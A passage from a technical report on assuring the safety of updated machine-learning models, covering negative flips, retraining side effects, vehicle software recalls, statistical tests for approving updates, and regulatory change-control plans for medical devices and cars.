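| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
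| **Total** | **9,600** | **400** | **10,000** |

The update corrects 300 errors and introduces 200 new ones, so the negative flip rate is 2 per cent. Those 200 are half of the new version's 400 errors.

Very different negative flip rates are compatible with the same two accuracy figures. An update could raise accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent by correcting 100 errors and making no new ones, or by correcting all 500 old errors and making 400 new ones. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, about 380 previously correct answers would become wrong.

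Negative flips deserve separate attention because nobody has prepared for them, whereas the system's makers and users may already have dealt with the old errors, for example by excluding low sun from the operating domain or by telling pilots about one confusing taxiway. In itself, a new error does no more damage than an old error of the same kind. The 200 lost answers may also be concentrated in one slice, such as night landings at a single airport, which the overall gain would hide.

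### How retraining affects cases it was not meant to change

In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many answers, so a change that corrects one answer can also alter others.

Suppose the runway model compares two strips of tarmac by their width and by the brightness of their markings or lights, and chooses the runway if this total is positive:

width difference + weight × brightness difference

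The weight on brightness starts at 0.5. In one snowy image, drifts cover the runway's edges, so the runway looks narrower than the taxiway (−0.2), but its lights are brighter (+0.3). The total is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05, so the model wrongly chooses the taxiway. Retraining on snowy images raises the weight to 1, which makes the total +0.1, and the model correctly chooses the runway.

On a clear day at another airport, the runway looks wider (+0.3) but the taxiway has fresh paint (−0.4). The total was +0.1 with the old weight, so the model chose the runway, but it is −0.1 with the new weight, so the model now chooses the taxiway. The retraining data contained no image of that airport. A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can trace such effects by hand. Picardi and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the data will affect the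 model.

Work on reducing negative flips goes back to at least 2021. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) also measured how many answers an update changes outside the topic it was meant for. They used about 34,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas, including medicine, law, science and news. They updated two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, by training a small set of extra weights on 2,000 examples from one area. They then compared the old and new answers on 11,945 questions kept out of training.

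They trained a medical update, a legal update and one that taught the model a new office rule that science and technology news should be filed under business. The last column below is calculated from their figures for the net change in accuracy and the share of answers that switched between right and wrong.

| Model and update | Answers changed on the intended topic | Answers changed elsewhere | Accuracy change elsewhere, in points | Negative flip rate elsewhere |
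|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | +1.1 | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | +0.2 | 3.6% |
| Qwen, news rule | 23.7% | 21.8% | −10.5 | 14.3% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | +0.8 | 5.9% |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | −0.5 | 6.2% |
| Llama, news rule | 25.4% | 30.5% | −11.0 | 17.4% |

The medical and legal updates each lost between 3 and 6 per cent of the answers outside the intended topic. A developer who looked only at accuracy there would have found almost nothing wrong. Numerical noise can't explain the losses, because grouping the questions differently altered less than 1 per cent of the unchanged models' answers.

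The news rule did more damage because its training examples always listed business as option C and science as option D, so the models partly learned to choose the letter C. On other topics, more than 80 per cent of the answers that changed became C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the share of answers that changed on other topics fell to 7.9 per cent for Qwen and 11.4 per cent for Llama. In another test, they trained Qwen on 400 deliberately altered facts, and 98 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions changed.

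Knowing the purpose of an update did not help to predict its side effects. Usama and Qadir scored each outside question by how closely it matched the update's description or its training data, but these scores predicted which answers would change at close to chance level (AUCs of 0.42 to 0.58). The gap between the old model's top two options was a much better predictor for the medical and legal updates (0.86 to 0.91). It was less useful for the news rule (0.64), which pushed answers strongly in one direction. Flips caused by hardware also depend on near-ties between the top two options.

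The experiment used language models that choose between lettered options, so its percentages do not apply to a camera model. As well as updates designed for the study, it tested ten publicly available modified versions of the same models. These changed 6 to 14 per cent of answers, while accuracy moved by no more than 1.7 points. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, gives a similar range for realistic updates, with old and new models agreeing on between 80 and 99.9 per cent of inputs.

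Developers can reduce the side effects by training the new version to repeat the old one's answers on other material. In Usama and Qadir's tests, this cut the changes elsewhere to between a third and a seventh of their original size for the medical and legal updates and the shuffled news rule. On one of the two models, it also reduced the small gain in medical accuracy.

### Users, software and monitors that fit the old model

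Pilots learn where guidance is unreliable, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In the example of 10,000 difficult approaches, if pilots know the old version's weak spots and notice 90 per cent of its 500 errors, 50 go unnoticed. After the update, 200 of those errors remain and 200 new ones appear. If pilots still notice 90 per cent of the remaining errors but only half of the new ones, because these occur in conditions where the guidance used to be right, 20 + 100 = 120 errors go unnoticed. That is more than twice as many as before, although the model now makes 400 errors instead of 500. Pilots would have to notice 85 per cent of the new errors to keep the unnoticed total at 50. Training pilots can help, but only if the makers know where the new errors occur.

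Software around the model can depend on its mistakes too. If the old version placed the runway three pixels too far left on average, engineers may have set the flight system to shift the position three pixels right. With a new version that lacks this bias, the same correction would put the guidance three pixels too far right. The software can also depend on how long errors last. The flight system ignores one or two wrong outputs in a row, which suits a model whose errors are brief. A new version that uses earlier images to steady its outputs might make fewer errors, but each could last long enough for the aircraft to follow it.

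Monitor thresholds become outdated for the same reason. In the earlier example, a confidence threshold of 0.90 let through at most 5 per cent of the old version's 500 errors, or about 25. Suppose the new version makes only 400 errors but is more confident, and gives a fifth of them a score above 0.90. The monitor then misses 80. A monitor of internal values depends even more on the version, because retraining can change what each value represents, and limits recorded from the old network may be meaningless for the new one. Picardi and colleagues propose a process in which engineers recreate the monitors whenever they retrain the model.

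### Tesla's false braking in 2021

An update can also disrupt a model without retraining it. Late on 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a software release over the air to drivers who were testing its "Full Self-Driving" features. By the next morning, some were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking.

Tesla explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). The car has two computer chips, one of which sleeps in certain parked modes. After the update, communication between the chips could fail when the car woke up. The neural networks that process video on the affected chip then ran less consistently than they should have, so the system could calculate a negative speed for another vehicle and warn the driver or brake for a danger that did not exist.

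Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release on cars that had not yet installed it. On the other cars, it restored earlier software, switched off the warnings and automatic braking, or did both. It reproduced the fault on Sunday evening, tested a fix overnight and began installing it on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault, and knew of no crashes or injuries.

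The networks could have passed every accuracy test on stored images, because the fault appeared only when the complete car went through a particular sequence of sleeping and waking. The emergency response was also risky, because switching off automatic braking removed a protection against real collisions. The account comes from the manufacturer, but the quick reproduction of the fault and the specific correction make it credible.

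### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while children might still have been crossing.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how an update to one component broke the behaviour of another. The software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses, and this feature had not caused the problem before. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo installed widely in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus, and the older feature made the car drive on.

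Tests of the prediction method alone might not have caught this, because the new method could have been more accurate on average and still have triggered the older feature at the wrong moment. Engineers had to test how the two behaved together at a stopped school bus.

The correction took longer than Tesla's:

- On 22 September, Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first event it later linked to the fault.
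- On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports, as NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records.
- Waymo's engineers found the cause during October, and on 30 October a company safety committee approved a special update.
- Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, and decided on a formal recall on 2 December.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, by 5 December the Austin school district knew of 20 incidents and Atlanta's knew of six, and Austin's had issued one of its citations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The fault in the August release may therefore not explain all the incidents.

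Incidents continued after the update. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining several in Austin, including those on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

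Most of the incidents happened after the correction, but it may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, and about a year has passed since, so the rate per bus encountered could have fallen. But the continuing incidents mean that the correction did not end the behaviour, either because it was incomplete or because there was another cause. When makers correct a fault, they need to check that the harmful event has stopped, as well as that the cause they identified has gone.

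### Training on records that the old model has changed

Developers often retrain a model on data collected while it was in use. People acted on its outputs during that time, so the records do not show what would have happened without it.

Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have the same set of warning signs, and 300 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model estimates their risk at 30 per cent, which is above the hospital's alert threshold of 20 per cent, so it alerts doctors to all of them. The doctors treat them early and prevent half of the cases, leaving 150. Because the records include the effect of that treatment, they now link the same signs to a risk of only 15 per cent. A model retrained on those records no longer raises an alert, the doctors stop treating such patients early, and 300 of the next 1,000 develop sepsis.

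Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict deaths, simulated doctors preventing some of them in response to its warnings, and retrained it on the altered records. Both times, they set the alert threshold to catch 90 per cent of deaths. After one retraining, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it did not flag) fell by 9 to 39 per cent. The loss depended on how often doctors followed the warnings and how well treatment worked, and hospitals seldom know either.

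Hiding the scores from staff, as in Tuttle and colleagues' study of Epic's sepsis model, would give cleaner records for retraining, but patients would not benefit from the alerts. A hospital that keeps the alerts on should at least record each one and the treatment that followed, so developers can try to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

The runway model can lose training data in a similar way. If its monitor rejects outputs in low sun and the aircraft climbs away, the camera never records the last part of those approaches. A new version trained on completed landings would have few examples of low sun close to the ground, the conditions in which the old version most needed to improve.

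## Showing that an updated model is still safe

The tests in a safety case were run on the old model, so they are not direct evidence about its replacement. Repeating every test and analysis for each update would be most cautious, but it could take months, while the faulty old version might stay in service. Engineers therefore need to know which parts of the safety case an update affects and how to get new evidence for those parts quickly.

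### Tracing a change through the safety case

A safety case links each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. To trace a change, engineers list everything it alters and find the evidence that came from those items. They then follow the links from that evidence to every claim that relies on it.

Suppose the makers of the runway model retrain it on images of snowy airfields so that operators can use it in snow. The camera, processor and network design stay the same.

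| Part of the safety case | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Reuse it for the old conditions and review it for snow |
| Old training images and their labels | Reuse the evidence |
| New snow images | Show that they are representative and correctly labelled |
| Accuracy and failures per landing | Test again, in the old conditions as well as in snow |
| Running time on the target hardware | Expect no change, but measure it again because this is quick |
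| Monitor thresholds | Set them again for the new version |
| Share of errors that the other defences catch | Measure it again |
| Fallback to satellite navigation | Reuse the evidence, since the fallback does not use the model |

Retraining can change the error limit that the model must meet. The limit of one persistent error in 10,000 landings assumes that the other defences catch 99 per cent of such errors. If they catch a smaller share of the new version's errors, the limit becomes stricter.

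### Transfer assurance

Picardi and colleagues point out that current practice would require a complete new assessment after any retraining. They propose *transfer assurance*, in which engineers keep some parts of the safety case fixed and reassess the others. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers leave much of a network unchanged and retrain only some of its layers.

The work starts before the first version enters service, when engineers go through the safety case and build monitors for the assumptions that could stop being true. In one of the paper's examples, developers trained a speech-recognition model on adult voices. They have no grounds for trusting it with a child's voice, so the system needs a monitor that recognises when the speaker is not an adult.

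Another example is a classifier that is right 87 per cent of the time. Its engineers consider this acceptable because they expect the system to meet the relevant objects only once every ten hours, which means 1.3 wrong answers per 100 hours. If the objects became three times as common, there would be 3.9 wrong answers per 100 hours, even at the same accuracy. A monitor that counts how often the model reports these objects could reveal the change.

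When a monitor raises an alert, or a developer wants to improve the model, engineers assess the effect on the safety case and record their reasoning in a change impact report. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to do this, because it takes judgement and an understanding of why each monitor exists.

Suppose children have started to use the speech model. The engineers could restrict it to adults and leave the model unchanged, or they could record children's voices and retrain it. If they retrain it, they would have to justify the new recordings and labels, test the new version and update the monitors, but they might not need to reassess the old recordings or the unchanged layers.

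Even when some layers stay unchanged, retraining the others can still change the model's answers for adults, so engineers can reuse their evidence about the old recordings but not their measurements of accuracy on adult voices. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that developers retrain in steps. They also found no guidance on when to collect more data, label it more finely or restrict the model's use. Their process shows where engineers need new evidence, but producing it requires other methods.

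### Comparing two versions on the same cases

The most direct method is to run both versions on the same labelled cases. On the earlier set of 10,000 difficult images, the new version fixed 300 of the old version's errors and broke 200 answers that were right. Suppose the model only has to choose between the runway and a parallel taxiway. Exactly one version is then right whenever they disagree, so they disagree on 500 images, and

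gain = (300 − 200) / 10,000 = 1.0 percentage point

The uncertainty in this figure also depends on the disagreements:

standard error = √(300 + 200 − (300 − 200)² / 10,000) / 10,000 ≈ 0.22 percentage points

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gain, from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. If the developers had tested each version on its own set of 10,000 images, the interval would have been wider, from about 0.4 to 1.6 points, because one set might have been slightly easier than the other.

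The new version is therefore very probably better on average but may still be worse in some conditions. Suppose 200 of the images show night approaches, and on these the new version fixes 2 answers and breaks 12. Accuracy at night falls by 5 points, with an interval of about 1.4 to 8.6. Night images make up only 2 per cent of the test, so this loss lowers the overall gain by 0.1 points. On the other 9,800 images, the gain is 1.1 points.

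If the two versions were equally good at night, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 12 would occur by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. Developers who checked 20 slices on which the versions were equally good would have a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one result that extreme. That possibility is not enough to dismiss the night result, because the developers have to show that the new version is safe at night and this result does not show it.

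### Why a lack of significant harm is not enough

Now suppose the test contains only 50 night images, and the update fixes 1 answer and breaks 4. Accuracy falls by 6 points, but the interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 3. It includes zero, so the loss is not statistically significant. A developer who approves every update that shows no statistically significant loss would approve this one, although the loss could be severe. Under that rule, a smaller test is easier to pass, and a test with no night images could never reveal a loss at night.

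A *non-inferiority test* assumes that the update is unacceptably worse until the data show otherwise. The makers decide beforehand how large a loss they can accept, perhaps 1 point, and approve the update only if the data rule out a larger one. The 50 night images cannot rule out a loss of 15 points, so the update fails.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, build a release procedure around this test:

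1. The developers choose the slices, the way of scoring answers and the largest acceptable loss for each slice.
2. They use development data to choose one candidate, and make no further changes to it.
3. They run the old model and the candidate on the same new, labelled cases.
4. They release the candidate only if it passes the non-inferiority test on every slice. Otherwise they keep the old model.
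5. If they repair a candidate that failed, they test it on new data.

With the error rate set at 5 per cent, the procedure has at most a 5 per cent chance of releasing a version that loses more than the accepted amount on any listed slice. Adding slices does not weaken this guarantee, because a harmful version must still pass the test on the slice it harms. However, a good version must pass on every slice, so each extra one makes it more likely to fail by chance.

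Zhang and colleagues compared a test for significant harm with a non-inferiority test in 20,000 simulated trials, each with 32 slices of 512 cases. On one slice, the new version lost 0.022 on the scoring scale, and the largest acceptable loss was 0.020. The test for significant harm released this version in 99.7 per cent of trials, compared with 2.6 per cent for the non-inferiority test. Because the loss was only just too large, the 99.7 per cent figure overstates how often the test for significant harm would miss serious harm. But in a separate calculation with a noisy measurement and a loss four times the acceptable amount, that test still released the new version 56 per cent of the time, compared with 0.08 per cent for the non-inferiority test.

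The stricter test can require a lot of data. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on a small network that reads handwritten digits, it kept the old model in all ten runs. In five of those runs, the candidates had average accuracies of 95.4 to 95.7 per cent, compared with 94.8 for the old model. There were only 35 to 37 test cases per digit, and the general-purpose formula in the procedure subtracts a safety margin from the measured gain:

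margin = √(2 × ln(20) / number of cases)

With 36 cases, the margin is 41 percentage points. The researchers allowed a loss of 3 points, so a candidate had to score 38 points higher on every digit to pass, which was impossible for a model that was already right about 95 per cent of the time. With the same formula, testing an update to the runway model would take about 60,000 night cases to rule out a loss of more than 1 point, even if the two versions scored the same. Methods that account for how rarely the versions disagree can need far fewer cases.

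### Testing many candidates on the same data

Reusing a test set makes results look better than they are. Suppose developers try 20 new versions of the runway model on the same 10,000 images. None is really better than the old one, and each gives a different output from it on about 500 images. If the chance errors in the 20 comparisons are independent, the best version will appear about 0.4 percentage points better on average. If the developers choose that version, the score they report will be partly due to chance. If they then adjust it and test it again, they gradually fit the model to the test set.

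Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful to release. Each had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, but at least one passed in 97.5 per cent of trials. When they divided the 5 per cent allowance among the 100 candidates, at least one passed in 3.0 per cent of trials. The simulation gave every candidate independent test results. Real versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so testing many of them would probably increase the chance of approving a harmful one by less.

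The cleanest solution is to choose a candidate on one set of data and test it once on another, but this can be difficult for a hospital with few labelled cases. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) proposes a way to use existing labelled data for both purposes. The method divides the data into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two and tests it on the third. It repeats this until each part has been used once for testing, then combines the results.

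BRIDGE then estimates the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing 20,000 random samples from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gain for each. It accepts an update only if the 5th percentile of these gains, a cautious estimate, is above a minimum.

Sunaryono compared this rule with the simple rule of accepting any update that raises the validation score. An accepted update counted as a false improvement if it tied with or did worse than the old model on data kept separate from the start.

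| Data | False improvements under the simple rule | Under BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% |
| Synthetic tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% |
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 14 datasets from the OpenML collection | 25.6% | 1.0% |

Small gains were the least reliable. Between 38 and 64 per cent of the updates that the simple rule accepted were false improvements when the validation score rose by half a point or less, compared with at most 4 per cent when it rose by more than 2 points. BRIDGE rejects small, uncertain gains, so it will also reject some real improvements.

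The clinical evaluation used existing records from six sources, so it does not show how patients would have fared if doctors had used the updated models. It measured *net benefit*, which counts correctly identified patients and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The reduction in false improvements was statistically clear across the 12 tasks but not across the six sources. The result across sources matters more for a new hospital, because tasks from one source may resemble each other.

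BRIDGE also provides weaker evidence about a single update than a test on new data does. It statistically limits the share of false improvements among many accepted updates. After accepting an update, BRIDGE chooses the candidate again using all three parts of the data, so the final version may differ from those it tested. It measures the overall gain, so it could accept the runway update that loses 5 points at night.

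### Labelling only the disagreements

As in back-to-back testing, the developers could have labelled only the 500 images on which the two runway models disagreed. The other 9,500 had no effect on the gain or its interval, because on each of them the models were either both right or both wrong.

Balachandran turned this into a procedure called DISCERN, which runs the old and new versions on the same unlabelled inputs from live use. An update can raise the error rate by at most the share of inputs on which the versions disagree. If they disagree on clearly less than 1 per cent of inputs, the developers can rule out a rise of 1 percentage point in the error rate without labelling anything.

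Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and DISCERN uses the labels to estimate the change in the error rate. It stops once the data show that the new version is worse, or that any increase in the error rate is smaller than the accepted amount. Its intervals remain valid even if developers check them after every case.

The saving depends on how often the versions disagree. If *ρ* is the share of disagreements and *ε* the largest acceptable loss, the number of labels grows roughly in proportion to

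- (ρ / ε)² when people label only disagreements
- ρ / ε² when they label cases without first comparing the two answers

The first number is *ρ* times the second. With 5 per cent disagreement, developers therefore need about a twentieth as many labels.

Balachandran tested the procedure, DISCERN, on 785 pairs of old and new models, most of them simple classifiers. With an acceptable loss of 1 point, 56 per cent of the tests of harmless updates needed no labels. When the old and new versions disagreed on more than 1 per cent of inputs, tests of harmless updates needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case. In the main experiment, DISCERN detected 651 of 660 updates that lost at least 2 points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 tests of harmless ones.

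One of the harmful updates simplified the model's table of weights and was meant only to make the model more efficient. It typically lowered accuracy by 14 points, whereas storing the weights with 8 or 4 bits had almost no effect on these models' accuracy.

The guarantee depends on how people choose the cases to label. They may use any information available before the right answer is known, including another model's guess about which disagreements look suspicious. But if they add a case because a pilot has complained about it, the sample will contain too many errors and the result will be biased. The procedure also scores only the model's answers, so developers need a modified version to check whether confidence scores are still accurate.

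### Declaring in advance what may change

DISCERN can approve an update without labels only if the new version behaves almost exactly like the old one. But a useful update should change some answers, so Usama and Qadir test whether the answers changed only where the developers intended.

Before training, the developers describe the region of inputs on which the model's behaviour may change. For the runway model, this could be images with snow on the ground. They publish a *hash* of the description, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the description. Otherwise, they could wait for the results and define the region to include every change they found. The region must also be reasonably small, because an update that is allowed to change behaviour on any input will always pass.

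After training, the developers run both versions on new inputs from outside the region and count how often the answers differ, which requires no labels. They need 451 inputs with no differences to show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 2 per cent of answers outside the region have changed.

A test with a fixed sample size would need 149 inputs. With the larger number, developers can check the result continuously and stop at any time. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary 95 per cent confidence limit after every five inputs, and wrongly approved 33 per cent of updates that were exactly at the 2 per cent limit. Their own method wrongly approved 0.05 per cent. A variant for a limit chosen in advance needs 172 inputs if no answers differ.

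None of Usama and Qadir's six medical, legal and news-rule updates passed with ordinary training, even with a limit of 5 per cent. When they also trained the new versions to repeat the old version's answers to other questions, all six passed after 200 to 1,750 inputs. All six passed again when the researchers retrained them and tested them on questions kept aside for a final check.

A limit of 5 per cent is far too loose for the runway model, since it would allow 30 changed outputs in an average approach. The makers could instead count landings in which the guidance differs by more than a small amount. To show that at most one landing in 10,000 differs this much, they would need almost 37,000 snow-free landings with no such difference. Few retrained models would pass, but one converted for a nearly identical processor might.

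The test shows where behaviour changed, but not whether the change was good. It counts a corrected error outside the region as a violation and does not check whether the model now works in snow. Because it uses an average, it can also miss a small group of inputs on which nearly every answer has changed.

Testing an updated model by comparing its answers with the original's works only for models with clear-cut answers. In open-ended chat, processing the same questions in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of replies even when the model was unchanged, and no update passed the test.

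### Restricting the weights before training

The methods described so far test a new version after training. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates in advance how much each weight is allowed to change.

For example, the earlier model with a single weight added the width difference to the weighted brightness difference and chose the runway if the total was positive. On the clear day, the total was 0.3 − 0.4 × weight, so the answer was right only if the weight was below 0.75. Retraining on snow raised the weight to 1, which made that answer wrong. If the engineers had capped the weight at 0.74, the total would have been +0.004 on the clear day and −0.2 + 0.3 × 0.74 = +0.022 for the snowy image, so both answers would have been right.

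The limit could also have blocked the correction. If the runway lights in the snowy image had been only 0.2 brighter than the taxiway, the weight would have had to exceed 1. A permitted update could then have corrected the error only by changing something else in the model.

For a real network, the method needs the old model, labelled cases from its existing task and the lowest acceptable accuracy. A program searches for a range for each weight and uses interval arithmetic to calculate the lowest accuracy that any combination of weights in those ranges could give. Developers may then retrain the model with any data and algorithm. If a weight leaves its range, they move it back to the nearest permitted value.

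The result applies to future cases only with an allowance for chance, which is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 test images at 95 per cent confidence. The calculated worst-case accuracy on those images would therefore have to be at least 96.2 per cent to guarantee 95 per cent accuracy on future cases.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network that learned handwritten digits two at a time. In the hardest version of the task, where the network had to distinguish all the digits it had seen so far, the method performed about as well as existing ways of reducing forgetting and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Average accuracy still fell as the network learned more digits. The largest set of permitted weights was not the most useful, because it mostly allowed changes to weights that hardly mattered.

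Interval arithmetic gives looser bounds as a network gets deeper, because each layer adds to the calculated uncertainty. The early layers of a deep network may therefore have almost no room to change. In their tests on photographs, the researchers retrained only the final layer of a larger network. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the new version does its new task.

### A series of acceptable losses

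An update can pass every test and still contribute to a slow decline. If the makers accept losses of up to 1 point per update, ten successive updates that each lose 0.9 points will lower accuracy by 9 points. Researchers call this *bio-creep*. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every new version with the same fixed reference model, or limiting the total loss across all updates.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a bad update will be approved by chance. Balachandran divides a total error allowance among all future updates, with a smaller share for each one, so that the chance of ever reaching a wrong verdict stays below 5 per cent. This does not prevent the ten losses of 0.9 points, because all ten verdicts would be correct.

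Usama and Qadir measured this kind of build-up by applying four updates in a row to each of two language models. With ordinary training, 19 per cent of one model's answers and 41 per cent of the other's had changed from the original model's outside all the declared regions. When they also trained each version to repeat earlier answers, the figures fell to 4.3 and 5.8 per cent. These were well below the maximums of 12.0 and 17.6 per cent calculated by adding up the limits for the individual updates.

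### What remains unproved when conditions change

Each method answers a different question, and each depends on the conditions in which the developers collected the data.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open | Under distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No listed slice loses more than the accepted amount | Slices that nobody listed | No guarantee |
| Sunaryono | Accepted updates are rarely false improvements | Losses on individual slices | No guarantee |
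| Balachandran | The average loss is below the accepted amount | Losses on slices that nobody tested separately | Covers only the average over the test period |
| Usama and Qadir | Few answers changed outside the declared region | Whether the changes are good | The limit becomes looser |
| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | Accuracy on the old task stays above a minimum | Whether the model learns the new task | Covers only the old conditions |

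The runway update shows how a shift can reverse a result without changing the model. It gains 1.1 points by day and loses 5 at night. If *q* is the share of night approaches, then

overall gain = 1.12 × (1 − q) − 5 × q

In the test, *q* was 2 per cent and the gain was 1.0 point. For an operator that flies 15 per cent of its approaches at night, the gain is only 0.2 points. Above about 18 per cent, the update makes the model worse overall.

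Usama and Qadir's limit can be adjusted for a shift of this kind. If no type of input becomes more than *w* times as common as it was in the test, the limit on changed answers grows by at most a factor of *w*. If night approaches increase from 2 to 15 per cent of inputs, *w* is 7.5, so a limit of 2 per cent becomes 15 per cent. For a type of input that never appeared in the test, *w* is infinite and the calculation gives no limit.

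In Balachandran's experiments, the 95 per cent intervals should have missed the true value in at most 5 per cent of tests. They missed it in 6.4 per cent when conditions changed gradually during the test and in 15.9 per cent when they changed in sudden bursts. Starting a new interval every 2,000 cases cut the misses to 0.01 per cent of intervals under gradual change and 6.5 per cent under sudden bursts. Shorter periods would follow the changes more closely but need more labels.

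These methods also compare only the models, but hazards depend on the whole system. Engineers still have to run the new version in the complete system, with its monitors and fallbacks, to catch faults like Waymo's with school buses and to count persistent errors over whole approaches.

The makers can record the conditions each result depends on as assumptions in the safety case and monitor whether they still hold, as Picardi and colleagues propose. For the runway update, they could track the share of approaches made at night and reassess the model if that share rises above the level they tested. This would not reveal a new kind of runway light, so they also need to find out about changes at the airports before the aircraft land there.

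## Approving an update and installing it across a fleet

In regulated industries, a new version that has done well in tests may still need approval before the makers can install it. An authority has approved the old version, and the law determines whether that approval also covers its replacement. The makers then have to install the new version on every unit without leaving any unusable, and watch for faults that the tests missed.

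### When a change needs a new decision

Each legal system lets makers carry out some changes alone and requires an outside decision on others.

| Law | Changes that need a new decision | What makers can settle in advance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical-device law | Those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that alter the intended use | Specific changes, with their tests and pass marks | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
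| EU AI Act | "Substantial modifications" | Changes described at the first assessment | The maker or, for many products, an independent assessor |
| UN Regulation 156, for cars | Those that affect the car's approval | The process for managing updates | A national approval authority |
| China's 2025 notice, for cars | Those that alter approved technical parameters or automated driving | Little, since makers must file each update first | The industry ministry |
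| EU aviation rules | Any change to the approved design | The maker's authority to approve minor changes itself | EASA, or the maker for minor changes |

The American system for medical devices is the most developed for machine learning. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise changes before the maker carries them out, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

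- The *Description of Modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes. It states whether people or software will carry them out, how often, and whether every unit will get the same change.
- The *Modification Protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install it. It includes the pass marks.
- The *Impact Assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

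The maker can then introduce a listed change without seeking approval again if it follows the protocol and keeps records. The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version to guard against a series of small losses. If a version fails its test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must not install it. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application.

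The guidance gives an invented example of software that raises an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. The maker retrains the model and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new application to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no tests for predictions.

The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan may break the law, and the FDA can seek a court order or seize the devices. The FDA's revised version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out that a plan does not give general permission for a device to keep learning by itself or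 for its maker to replace the model freely.

### An update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. The FDA authorised the first version together with a change control plan. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the system uses the first version's model instead.

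*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the system on the same 300 patients. The new version found 44.6 per cent of the 83 patients with the disease, up from 41.0, and correctly cleared 88.0 per cent of the others, up from 86.6. The plan required a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 percentage points, and the new version passed on both measures.

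The two versions disagreed on only 10 patients. The reported percentages imply that the new version was right on 8 of them and the old one on 2, so the update broke few correct answers. But finding 3 more of the 83 patients is weak evidence of an improvement, because the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1. The margin was also so wide that a version that found only 32 per cent of cases could have counted as acceptable if the test had been large enough to measure the loss precisely.

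The first version had been tested on the same 300 patients, and this test set will become less informative if the company keeps using it to judge new versions. Several of the researchers work for the company.

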